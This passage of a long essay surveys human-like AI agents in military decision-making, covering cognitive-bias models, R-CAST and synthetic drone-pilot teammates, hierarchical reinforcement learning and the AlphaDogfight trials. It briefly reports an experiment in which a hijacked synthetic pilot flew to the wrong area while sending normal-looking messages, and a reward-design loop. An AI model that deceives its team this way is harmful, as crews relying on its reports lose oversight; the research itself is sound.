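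This is much closer to imagining an action than multiplying a score by 2 is. Blue can still foresee only events its designers chose, and a gap in the simulator meant it could not tell whether the red tanks had seen it. Kunde and Darken reported, from an experiment they called preliminary, that Blue's predictions and firing were similar to people's.

Raza's RPD-Soar combined the RPD model with Soar, the architecture also used in TacAir-Soar. *Command agents with human-like decision making strategies* (2010), a Cranfield University thesis on RPD-Soar, reports tests in typical tactical scenarios.

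The agent recognised situations as the context changed, imagined the results of possible actions, and varied its choices by sometimes picking a reasonable option that was not the best. It also learned by "chunking", in which Soar stores the result of its reasoning as a new rule so that it can skip those steps next time. The same program could therefore start as a novice that works through every step and become an expert that acts at once. These tests show that the agent has abilities the theory describes, but they don't show that it makes the same choices as officers.

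### Fitting old data and predicting new behaviour

Programmers can often adjust a model until it reproduces results they have already seen. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's AMBR project (Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation), which Kevin Gluck and Richard Pew described in a 2005 book, tested separately whether models could predict new results. Four teams modelled people learning which requests to accept in a simplified air-traffic control job. The teams first fitted their models to data on how people learned, then predicted how people would handle unfamiliar requests before seeing the results. The models matched the learning data much better than they predicted responses to the unfamiliar requests, and the teams revised them afterwards. RPDAgent was never tested in this way.

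The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, studied human error more directly. From 2010 to 2014, its ICArUS programme paid teams to build models of sensemaking based on how the brain works. The test problems resembled the earlier example of an analyst with a map of armed groups' past attacks. The analyst gives each group a probability of having carried out the latest attack, receives further intelligence, revises the probabilities and decides where to send limited resources.

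Because the designers of the task set the probabilities, there is a correct answer to compare people with. Suppose that the map gives groups A, B, C and D probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A new report is three times as likely if C is responsible as if any other group is. Bayes' rule multiplies C's 20 by 3, which makes the total 140 instead of 100, so C's new probability is

60 / 140 ≈ 43%

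and A's falls to 29%. An analyst who anchors on the first estimate might raise C only to 30%. An analyst with confirmation bias might ask next for intelligence about A, the early favourite, and give it too much weight.

People can also go wrong after getting the probabilities right. If the score is the share of patrols sent against the guilty group, the best plan is to send them all against C, which gives an expected score of 43%. Many people divide resources roughly in line with the probabilities. This is called probability matching, and here it gives

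0.29² + 0.21² + 0.43² + 0.07² ≈ 32%

MITRE, which evaluated the programme, scored how closely a model matched people separately from how well it performed. The separation matters because a model that always gave the Bayesian answer would perform perfectly but match people badly, and one that anchored exactly as people do would match them well but perform badly.

### Where the biases came from

Christian Lebiere and colleagues described their model for the programme in the 2013 paper *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*. The model used ACT-R, a cognitive architecture in which the memory retrieved depends on how recently and often the agent has used it and how well it fits the present case.

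The model stores examples of revising a probability and uses them instead of applying Bayes' rule. When it receives a new report, it retrieves a blend of the most similar examples. Suppose the right answer is 50% and the closest examples ended at 50%, 40% and 30%. If they have equal weight, the blend is 40%. Blending pulls strong revisions towards the middle, so even without a rule that adds bias, the model revises its probabilities too little, much as people do when they anchor.

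The researchers compared the model with two groups of people, including one whose answers they had not used to develop it. They reported that it correctly predicted the presence and size of four biases: anchoring, confirmation bias, probability matching, and representativeness, which means judging by how typical something looks. This is stronger evidence of a behaviour match than there is for RPDAgent, because the errors follow from a general account of memory and the model was tested on new data. It also offers some support for a process match, although another mechanism could produce the same errors. The evidence comes from a controlled task with known probabilities, which real analysts seldom have.

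### When a faithful copy is useful

Some of an expert's errors are easy to keep out of a machine, but others are hard to remove. TacAir-Soar shows that a designer can leave out slips and misreadings of dials without changing the decision. Averaging over many flights removes an expert's random variation. But in Lebiere's model, anchoring bias comes from the same blending that produces the answer. Replacing the blending with Bayes' rule removes the bias, but the engineer can then no longer claim that the machine reaches its answer as a person would.

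The biases may be worth keeping in a training simulation, because trainees who practise against an enemy commander who never clings to a first impression may not learn to exploit one who does. But the errors have to be those of the opponent being simulated. RPDAgent reproduces the choices of officers from the United States and its partners, so it could be a poor guide to an opponent with different training and different views about casualties.

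Intelligence analysts could also study their own judgment using an agent that reproduces it, errors included. If the agent shows that people tend to stay with group A after a certain sequence of reports, an agency can warn its analysts or present the reports in another order.

An agent that copies an expert's errors would be a poor second opinion. Suppose an analyst is wrong in 20% of cases. If an independent program is also wrong in 20% of cases, both will be wrong in only 4%, so the program will usually disagree when the analyst makes a mistake. A perfect copy will be wrong whenever the analyst is, and its agreement will make the wrong decision look safer.

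The search aircraft may have nobody aboard to disagree with its assessment. If it first classifies the truck as a farm vehicle and then detects men loading tubes into the back, it should revise that estimate as far as the evidence justifies. Copying people's reluctance to revise would not help the pilot or the column. Some biases can be by-products of useful shortcuts, and an aircraft with seconds to act may need shortcuts too. But a designer should choose them to suit the aircraft's time limits and computing power, which differ from a person's.

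### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Large language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human biases without anyone intending it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Simon Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, and found every bias in at least some of the models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are better evidence of what training on human text can produce than of how large the biases are today.

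An agent can also share a named bias with people and still make different errors. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might say no when asked whether the search aircraft should leave the pilot to follow the truck, and no again when asked whether it should keep searching and let the truck go. Knowing how people usually err would not prepare an operator for these contradictory answers.

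Researchers can also deliberately train a language model to copy people. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed the cover story or the structure of a task.

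Centaur matches human behaviour on far more tasks than RPDAgent or Lebiere's model, with much less manual work for each, but it explains less. A reader of Lebiere's model can trace anchoring to the blending of memories, and can predict that it will shrink if the remembered examples are closer to the new case. Centaur's predictions of anchoring come from billions of trained parameters, and their accuracy alone does not show whether anything inside the model resembles human memory. Most of its training data also came from ordinary volunteers in short experiments, so Centaur could learn little from them about the mistakes that fire commanders or fighter pilots make.

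## Do human-like agents help human teams under pressure?

Most of the tests described so far compared an agent with one person doing the same job. In a team, an agent also has to tell its colleagues what they need to know when they need it, and they have to cope with its mistakes. Two research programmes put agents modelled on human thinking into simulated military teams and compared these teams with all-human ones.

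### R-CAST and its stored experiences

Xiaocong Fan and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University built R-CAST, an agent that applies Klein's recognition-primed decision model to teamwork. It works from stored "experiences", which the researchers wrote after watching people do the job. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2006), in *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making*, give an example for an agent that monitors crowds in a city. In plain English it reads:

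- Cue: two crowds are close together
- Expectation: they will move closer
- Anomaly: they move apart
- Goal: keep the peace
- Action: warn the team that the two threats are converging

When a report matches the cue, the agent sends the warning and then checks later reports against the expectation. If the crowds move apart, it drops the action. R-CAST arranges its experiences from general to specific, so the agent can then return to a more general experience and look for a better match from there.

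In *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2005) describe an agent that counts how many of each experience's cues hold and picks the experience with the most. Before acting, it adds the plan's expected effects to its store of facts and checks whether they would achieve the goal, which is a very simple form of imagining the action. If a crucial expectation later fails, the agent again searches all its experiences for that type of decision, but if a minor one fails, it only refines the current match.

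The search aircraft might store an experience for a lone truck on a farm road, which includes the expectation that the truck will turn off before the bridge. If the truck drives on, an R-CAST agent would go back to "unidentified vehicle near the column" and start again. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the programmer having written the right expectation.

In the 2005 experiment, six teams of three people defended an airport and a supply route. One person identified approaching units, another commanded a tank and the third drove a supply truck. In six other teams, R-CAST agents took all three roles and one person helped the agent in charge of the tank. The teams faced nine scenarios at different speeds. At the highest speed, the mission was almost impossible for the all-human teams, while the teams with agents destroyed 36% of the enemy units. The agents' advantage in supplies delivered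 was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

The one person in each agent team had only to click a button showing the pattern in which the approaching units were moving. Fan and colleagues gave this task to a person because people are generally better at spatial reasoning. In a separate test with frequent changes of pattern, the agent switched to a new plan whenever its partner reported the change in time. So the agent adapted well, but a person did the part of the recognition that was hardest to program.

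### Twenty teams in a simulated city

The 2006 experiment used students and officers from the US Army's Reserve Officer Training Corps. Each team used nine squads and one bomb-disposal team to monitor or disperse crowds, capture insurgents and remove bombs. An intelligence officer read incoming reports, looked up details and sent alerts to an operations officer, who decided where the units should go.

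Each of the nine scenarios lasted ten minutes and combined one of three workloads (six, nine or twelve active targets) with one of three tempos (reports switched to a different type of target every 15, 10 or 5 seconds). Ten two-person teams went through all nine. Ten more teams then did the same, each with one person as the operations officer, an R-CAST agent as the intelligence officer, and a second agent advising the operations officer.

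| Measure | People only | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks issued | 23.73 | 32.52 |
| Times when every unit was busy | 3.07 | 3.84 |
| Units moved from one task to another | 4.97 | 11.65 |
| Wrong choice of unit | 0.443 | 0.207 |
| Failure to check nearby buildings | 0.556 | 0.336 |

The teams with agents issued 37% more tasks and handled significantly more valuable sets of targets. Their results varied less from team to team. Performance still levelled off as the tempo rose, so the agents raised the limit on what a team could handle without removing it.

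### What produced the improvement?

This improvement is hard to credit to human-like reasoning, because the agents also helped in several other ways. The advising agent coloured targets by priority and listed how many more units each needed, which the all-human teams had to work out themselves. It also automatically filled in the type of operation and the check on nearby buildings.

It chose units with a conventional formula. When there were too few free units for a new target, the agent considered taking some from an existing task. Leaving out a weight for the cost of each kind of unit, it gave each target the score

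(value ÷ units needed) × (time before the target disappears ÷ distance of the farthest unit)

and took the units if the new target's score was sufficiently higher than the old one's.

In the experiment, a high-threat insurgent was worth 200 points and needed four squads, or 50 points a squad. A medium-sized crowd with an enemy in it was worth 40 points and needed two squads, or 20 points a squad. Suppose both will be there for another 60 seconds, and the squads are 1 kilometre from the crowd and 2 kilometres from the insurgent. The insurgent scores 50 × 60 / 2 = 1,500 and the crowd scores 20 × 60 / 1 = 1,200, so the agent may move the squads to the insurgent. If the insurgent is 3 kilometres away, his score drops to 1,000 and the squads stay with the crowd.

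This is sensible arithmetic, but it doesn't involve recognizing past cases. The agent also recommended the nearest suitable units, and a choice of unit counted as wrong if a nearer one was available. The fall in wrong choices from 0.443 to 0.207 is therefore what one would expect from a program that measures distances. Similarly, the checking of buildings improved because the agent did it.

Replacing the human intelligence officer may have helped too. Under stress, some of these officers ignored the map, and some kept working on crowds when the new reports were about bombs. A simple program that forwarded every important report would also have avoided these problems.

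The agents sometimes recommended a unit that was no longer the closest or misjudged which buildings were nearby, because their information about the city was updated only periodically. A search aircraft would have the same problem with a truck it last saw a minute ago, which could have travelled almost 700 metres at 40 kilometres an hour.

The order of the experiments also favoured the agents. The researchers ran the all-human teams first, used what they learned to write the agents' experiences and advice, and then tested the agents on the same nine scenarios. To isolate the value of recognition, they would have needed some scenarios nobody had seen and another group with the same display, automation and formula, but with a plain alarm rule instead of the stored experiences.

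Fan and colleagues suggested keeping a human intelligence officer in real operations and giving that person an agent as well. They expected this to work better because information in real operations may be missing or unreliable, and people can reason about imperfect information. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

### A synthetic pilot for a drone crew

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a much more human-like agent, a synthetic pilot that served as a teammate. It ran on ACT-R, the cognitive architecture behind Lebiere's model of biased analysts, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, explains that it had to make human-like mistakes and delays, because trainees who practise with a perfect teammate will expect the same of their teammates in the field.

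The synthetic pilot imitated a human pilot in detail. To choose a destination, it had to click forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 waypoints. It worked out which way to click by recalling the alphabet in six chunks, following a model of how people remember it from the song they learn as children, whereas a normal program would compare the names directly. It also had to stop working the controls while it read a message.

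The pilot worked with a human navigator and a human photographer to photograph ground targets. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot information about the route, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. They communicated only by typed messages.

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared 30 crews over five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who knew the job and followed a script for requesting and passing on information.

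| Average score | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own performance | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with synthetic pilots and crews with novice pilots did not differ significantly in team performance. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) describes the synthetic crews as performing "as well at the mission level". That is a little strong, since team scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 95 points and ten crews are too few to show that two groups are equal. The synthetic pilot was clearly worse than novices at its own job, and its crews were slower at each target.

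In 120 earlier trial runs with simple programs as teammates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, well above the novices' 765. With human teammates, its average fell to 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices'. An engineer who had seen only the trial runs would have expected it to outperform the average human pilot.

Even the score of 608 may be too high, because in four of its 50 missions the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crew altogether, and the researchers replaced the scores from those missions with statistical estimates. This makes sense for measuring how well the pilot flew when it worked, but a crew on a real mission would have to cope with a pilot that had stopped responding.

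The crews also made allowances for the synthetic pilot, even though the project had taken more than a decade and cost millions of dollars. The researchers gave the human teammates message templates and told them to avoid abbreviations and spelling mistakes. For example, the synthetic pilot would probably not have recognised "haere" as the waypoint "H-area", because "haere" looks too much like "here". Myers suggests that teammates may have changed how they worked to make up for some of the synthetic pilot's weaknesses.

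### Asking for information instead of offering it

Good crews tend to send information before anyone asks for it. Crews with the synthetic pilot sent an average of 14.9 general status updates, compared with 19.3 in novice crews and 25.5 in expert crews, and they repeated requests more often. People in the novice and expert crews asked about each other's status less as the missions went on, presumably because they had learned what their colleagues would need, but the synthetic crews kept asking as often as before.

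The researchers measured the timing of each crew's coordination with a ratio. If the navigator sends the route information at time *I*, the pilot and photographer negotiate at time *N*, and the photographer reports a good picture at time *F*, then

coordination score = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

If information arrives at 100 seconds, negotiation begins at 160 and feedback comes at 200, the score is (200 − 100) / (200 − 160) = 2.5. A score below 1 means that negotiation began before the information arrived. No single value is best for every target, so the researchers looked at how the score changed from one target to the next.

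In a later talk, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cooke (2019) reported that coordination was most stable in the synthetic crews. Their messages were also the most predictable, followed by those of the expert crews and then the novice crews. A crew needs some routine so that its members know what to expect, but it also has to change that routine when something unexpected happens.

The synthetic pilot had a detailed model of one person's memory, attention and hand movements, but little ability to anticipate its colleagues' needs. Imitating an individual in this detail did not produce good teamwork. The expert pilot improved the whole crew, partly by following a script about who needed what information and when. Programmers could put such a script into software that does not imitate human memory, and that software would be a useful comparison for any future synthetic teammate.

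### When events depart from the script

Both programmes included unexpected events. In the drone missions, the researchers added "roadblocks", such as an unplanned target, which a crew could deal with only by passing on the right information in time. An expert crew's odds of dealing with a roadblock were about four times a novice crew's and about seven times a synthetic crew's. Synthetic crews did worse than novice crews on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

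Grimm, Demit and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, examined how much each crew changed its behaviour when conditions changed. They used entropy, which is higher when a system spreads its time over more arrangements. If *p* is the share of time spent in each arrangement, then

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A crew that keeps to one pattern of messages scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among four patterns scores 2. Synthetic crews reorganised their messages, their use of the controls and the aircraft's movements less than expert crews did. Novice crews changed their flying but not their messages much, and they also struggled with roadblocks. This suggests that changing the flying is not enough unless someone tells the photographer. These results do not prove that more reorganisation would help, since the expert crews may have reorganised more because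 they knew what to do.

A later experiment tested how people cope when the synthetic pilot fails. Cooke reports results for 22 crews (21 elsewhere in the same talk) that flew ten missions over two sessions. A trained experimenter secretly played the synthetic pilot so that the researchers could control when and how it failed.

| What went wrong | Share of cases in which crews recovered |
|---|---|
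| A display failed | 65% |
| The pilot misunderstood a message | 64% |
| An attacker took over the pilot, which flew into the wrong area while sending normal-looking messages | 41% |

Over the missions, crews got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings, and their trust in the pilot fell. The attack came only once, in the last ten minutes of the last mission, so the crews had no chance to learn from it. It is still the case in the table most like the painted red cross, because the messages looked normal and the crew had no obvious reason for doubt. No crew had a human pilot who failed in the same ways, so the experiment can't show whether people recover better from a human colleague's mistakes.

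R-CAST seems to have coped better with change than the synthetic pilot did, but the changes it faced were easier. In the 2005 test, an approaching unit could switch only between six patterns that the designers had defined, and a person told the agent when it did. The synthetic pilot had to work out from its colleagues' messages that the plan had changed. R-CAST's ability to abandon a failed expectation is a good way to handle known alternatives, but there is no evidence yet on how it would handle a pattern missing from its list. The drone experiments suggest that an agent's colleagues also need to know when its expectation has failed.

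### Do language models make better teammates?

Large language models have largely solved the synthetic pilot's trouble with spelling and phrasing, but coordination has improved less evenly. In *NestRL* (2026), an agent using GPT-6.1 succeeded every time in a cooperative cooking task with simulated partners whose behaviour was fixed. When the partners also adapted to the agent, its general knowledge did not ensure that it adapted as each setting required. As was partly true of the synthetic pilot, good results with predictable partners were a poor guide to results with less predictable ones.

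The synthetic pilot's crews relied heavily on asking questions, but language models may have the opposite problem. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people on tasks that required sharing information without revealing secrets. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.78 for asking the right questions, and the best model setup, based on GPT-5, scored 0.32. The size of this gap is uncertain because the human groups covered only five scenarios and another language model did the scoring. It may also be out of date, because newer models have replaced GPT-5.

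People also fail to share information. In *TeamBench* (2026), 11 teams of three people worked on tasks with separate roles. When asked what had gone wrong, participants cited time pressure in 17 of 32 surveys and information not reaching the right role in 14. An agent that anticipates what information each role needs could therefore help even a competent human team.

Teams of people and AI agents outscored all-human teams in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, which used a simulated emergency-response task and no language models. So an artificial teammate does not always make coordination worse, and the effect probably depends on how much the team members need from one another. R-CAST fits this explanation, since its agents could do most of their work without waiting for a person.

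Believing that a teammate is artificial can change how people perform. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the "AI" was really a human expert, yet all-human teams still did better overall than teams with the supposed AI. The gap was not significant on easy tasks, and the supposed AI appeared to hurt performance most on hard ones. Part of the difference between human and synthetic crews may therefore come from the label and not from the way the agent thinks.

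A fluent agent can also make people too passive. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, 25 people without first-aid training treated a bleeding mannequin with instructions from an early version of ChatGPT playing an emergency call taker. They followed its instructions even when these were inconsistent or wrong. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes would sound at least as convincing.

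*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) is the recent experiment closest to the aircraft's mission. A language model guided people through a simulated search, and they rescued more victims per step than they did without it, but no more in total. Eye-tracking suggested that experts kept checking the surroundings while novices relied more on the guidance. If the same happened over the valley, an experienced operator might still notice that the truck had turned towards the bridge, while a novice might miss the turn because they were watching the aircraft's next suggestion.

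## Does a breakdown designed by people beat one that a machine learns?

People wrote the breakdowns for most of the agents described so far, such as TacAir-Soar's hierarchy of goals and R-CAST's stored experiences. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns what to do by trial and error. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward for how well it did. Over many attempts, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that links each situation to an action, to collect as much reward as possible. A program learning to search the valley might gain 100 points for finding the pilot and lose one for each minute of flight. Nobody would have to specify how to search, but at first the program would fly around mostly at random. If it never happened to find the pilot, it would have almost nothing to learn from.

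Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among several policies. A top-level policy picks a lower-level one, such as "search this slope" or "return to base", which flies the aircraft until the task ends or the top-level policy picks again. Usually a programmer chooses the lower-level tasks, and the machine learns how to do each one and when.

### Two doors

Subgoals can greatly reduce a planner's search, as the earlier halfway-point example showed, but they can also lock in a worse solution. Suppose a robot in a room with two doors has to reach a goal in the next room, and its programmer divides the task into "leave the room" and "go to the goal".

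| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Farther | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The robot learns to leave the room as quickly as possible, so it uses the nearer door and then takes the shortest path to the goal. It has done both parts perfectly, but the trip takes 11 steps instead of 7.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards. A solution is *recursively optimal* if each part is the best one for its own subtask, given the parts below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if the whole does as well as any solution that fits the hierarchy. The 11-step trip is only recursively optimal, while the 7-step trip is hierarchically optimal. Even the 7-step trip may not be the best possible. If the robot could reach the goal in 5 steps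 by climbing through a window, but the programmer had defined "leave the room" as using a door, the robot would never learn that route.

The programmer can fix the choice of door by also penalizing the robot for what comes afterwards, so that it compares 2 + 9 with 4 + 3. But this requires knowing the 9 and the 3, which means solving the second room first, and both numbers change if the goal moves. Dietterich describes a method that starts with guesses and improves them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and is not always faster than solving it undivided. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another remedy, which is to give the subtask more information, such as the destination. The robot can then learn to use different doors for different trips, but "leave the room" is no longer a simple skill that it can learn once and reuse anywhere,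 which was a large part of its appeal.

Dietterich also found that subtasks are easy to define badly. Suppose the second subtask counts as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. If a door is closer than the goal, the robot will leave through it, the first subtask will send it back in, and this will repeat forever.

When a hierarchy helps, it may be mainly because it improves exploration. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the possible benefits separately on simulated movement, navigation and manipulation tasks. Most of the improvement came from better exploration, and simpler ways of exploring without a hierarchy did about as well. For example, the search aircraft will see more of the valley if it commits to one slope for ten minutes than if it picks a new direction every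 second.

A machine can also learn how to divide a task into subtasks, so a system can have a breakdown that people didn't design. Researchers call this option discovery, according to the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025). An algorithm works out where each subtask can begin, how to carry it out and when to stop. However, an operator might not recognise the subtasks that are useful to a machine.

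### Lockheed Martin's three fighting styles

In 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s at close range. The entries ranged from rule-based systems to pure machine learning. Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, is the clearest example of a system in which people designed the breakdown and a machine learned the parts.

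Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how they built it. They trained three policies, each with its own rewards, and drew on fighter pilots' advice:

- Control Zone tries to get behind the opponent, into a position that the opponent can't shake off.
- Aggressive Shooter attacks from any direction, including head-on. It earns more for close shots, which do the most damage but leave it open to a counter-attack.
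- Conservative Shooter also attacks from any direction but earns the same for a shot at any range, so it tends to hold a scoring position even when the damage is small.

Three policies each fly in a different style. A learned selector chooses between them ten times a second, and the chosen policy sends 50 control commands a second. The researchers trained the three policies for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week.

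Each style could win a whole fight by itself, unlike a subgoal such as "leave the room". Lockheed divided the problem by fighting style rather than by stage or subgoal, so this is a mild form of decomposition. The researchers tested the version they entered in the final by running 100 fights against each of three opponents.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Shooter | 62 | 26 | 12 |
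| Aggressive Shooter | 65 | 16 | 19 |
| The first version of the agent, with only two styles | 64 | 15 | 21 |

The agent clearly beat two of the styles it switches between. Pope and colleagues also report that it won at least as often as its best single style against any opponent, so switching between styles seems to have helped.

These scores somewhat overstate the agent's strength. It trained against opponents that included individual styles, which were frozen and could not adapt to it. The researchers also chose this version from 13 because it had the best record against these same three opponents. It won 134 more of the 300 fights than it lost, but a version whose selector had trained for one day less won only 116 more than it lost. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare the agent with a single, undivided policy that had as much training as all the agent's parts together. The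 results therefore show that three styles with a selector beat one style, but not that a divided learner beats an undivided one.

### Why did Heron win?

Falco, built by Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the competition. According to the organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), it beat Lockheed's agent 16–4 in the final and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, but Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the matches against people don't show which design is better.

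Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, said the team had not tried to combine "any kind of expert systems" with its reinforcement learning, Tech Monitor reported. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Falco learned from a simple reward, based mainly on the angle and distance to its target, over the equivalent of 31 years of flight. Nobody had programmed its best-known tactic, shooting head-on as the aircraft first met. Darcey thought the agents had become so good at conventional dogfighting that many fights were ending in draws, and that agents that tried head-on shots started winning more.

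It is tempting to read 16–4 as a victory of undivided learning over human design. But the two agents differed in several other ways.

| | Lockheed Martin | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Learned selector and three human-chosen styles | Reinforcement learning with no expert system |
| Rewards | Many components, different for each style | Simple, mainly angle and distance |
| Learning algorithm | Soft actor-critic | Proximal policy optimisation |
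| Control commands per second | 50 | About 10 |
| Training opponents | 30, plus itself | A league of 102 agents |

Any of these differences could have decided the final. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Bell attributed many of the wins over Lockheed to smooth control. When both aircraft were pointing at each other, Falco kept its opponent in its sights slightly longer. Heron had also started with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Lockheed used, but its agent stopped improving until Heron switched algorithms. Darcey said rivals caught up in the months before the final, and he was not sure Heron would have won in June or July. Because the result might have been different within two months, it is weak evidence on whether problems should be divided.

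Heron also relied on human structure. Its engineers trained agents to handle the aircraft expertly before training them to recognise opportunities, which is a human order of learning. A reward for angle and distance contains some of what a pilot knows, too. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards of this kind limit what an agent can discover, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They add that such rewards can encourage unintended behaviour, which happened with the robot that earned its reward for leaving the room.

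### A cleaner test with racing drones

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to isolating the effect of dividing the problem. Engineers usually split drone racing into planning a path and controlling the drone to follow it. The paper compares two such systems with a single learned policy rewarded for progress through the gates. One divided system followed a precisely timed trajectory. The other, called contouring control, followed a path but could adjust its progress along it.

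| Share of successful flights | Timed trajectory | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, used to design all three | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The timed trajectory was the fastest in the simple simulator, with an average lap of 4.92 seconds against 5.14 for the learned policy. It used all the motors' power to do this, which left none for correcting errors. Slowing down solved this problem in earlier work, where thrust was capped at a lower level and the same approach succeeded every time on a real drone. But a lap took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the learned policy. The learned policy also outraced three professional pilots at a public event.

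To test whether reinforcement learning was simply a better way to find a solution, the researchers used it to train a policy that followed the planned trajectory. That policy failed in the realistic simulator too, and it followed the trajectory less accurately than the conventional controller. A policy trained with the same algorithm to make progress through the gates passed them all. The advantage therefore came from removing the division between planning a trajectory and following it.

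This is good evidence that a fixed breakdown can reduce performance, for a reason similar to the one in the two-door example. The planner commits to a path without accounting for how hard it will be for the controller to follow. But an engineer chose this division, and a human pilot may not separate planning from control when racing. The drone also flew a fixed course, where the order of the gates was known. Results from car racing are similar. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reviews work on vehicles at the limit of their grip and concludes that reinforcement learning now outperforms the best planning-based controllers there.

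### Knowing where the enemy is

The AlphaDogfight programs received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Darcey agreed that this gave Falco a great advantage over the pilot. Aviation Week adds that the pilot felt none of the physical strain of hard turns, and that the simulation left out the training rules that keep real aircraft 500 feet apart and forbid most head-on shots. Pilots, unlike Falco, have habits built around those rules.

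For the search aircraft, the more serious limitation is that Falco never had to identify a target. The only other aircraft was its opponent, whose location was known, although its next move was uncertain. The trials therefore provide very little evidence about how to handle a truck under canvas.

Later simulations have removed some of this information. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three aircraft to fight other teams of three. People again chose the styles, called "engage", "attack" and "defend", and a learned commander picked one for each aircraft. The commander saw only the two nearest enemies and the nearest friend, so it never saw all three enemies at once. The researchers report that the hierarchy improved learning and combat performance.

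They trained the styles in one-on-one fights, because information about other aircraft might interfere with precise control. This is sensible, but it risks repeating the two-doors problem, because a policy trained to get behind a single enemy never had to deal with a second one behind it. The commander can respond only by switching styles, and the "defend" style also accounts only for the nearest enemy. The fights also didn't test deception, which is a more serious problem than missing information, since no aircraft pretended to be friendly.

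### From the simulator to real aircraft

AI has since flown real fighters. In 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, flew a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). The next year an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Secretary of the Air Force at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet, according to Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024).

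The April 2026 tests are more relevant to uncertainty. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flying the X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. The agents therefore had to rely on what the sensor could detect, whereas Falco had received exact positions from the simulator. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). Nothing suggests that it was disguised as something else.

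By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was turning to combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At longer range a pilot can't see the other aircraft, so identifying it is much harder. In December an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-42, fired live missiles for the first time (Greenbaum, 2026). In July DARPA (2026) quoted its programme manager as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of war.

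These flights show that AI can control fighters outside a simulator, but they were demonstrations and did not compare different ways of dividing the task.

### Sutton's argument and the engineers' reply

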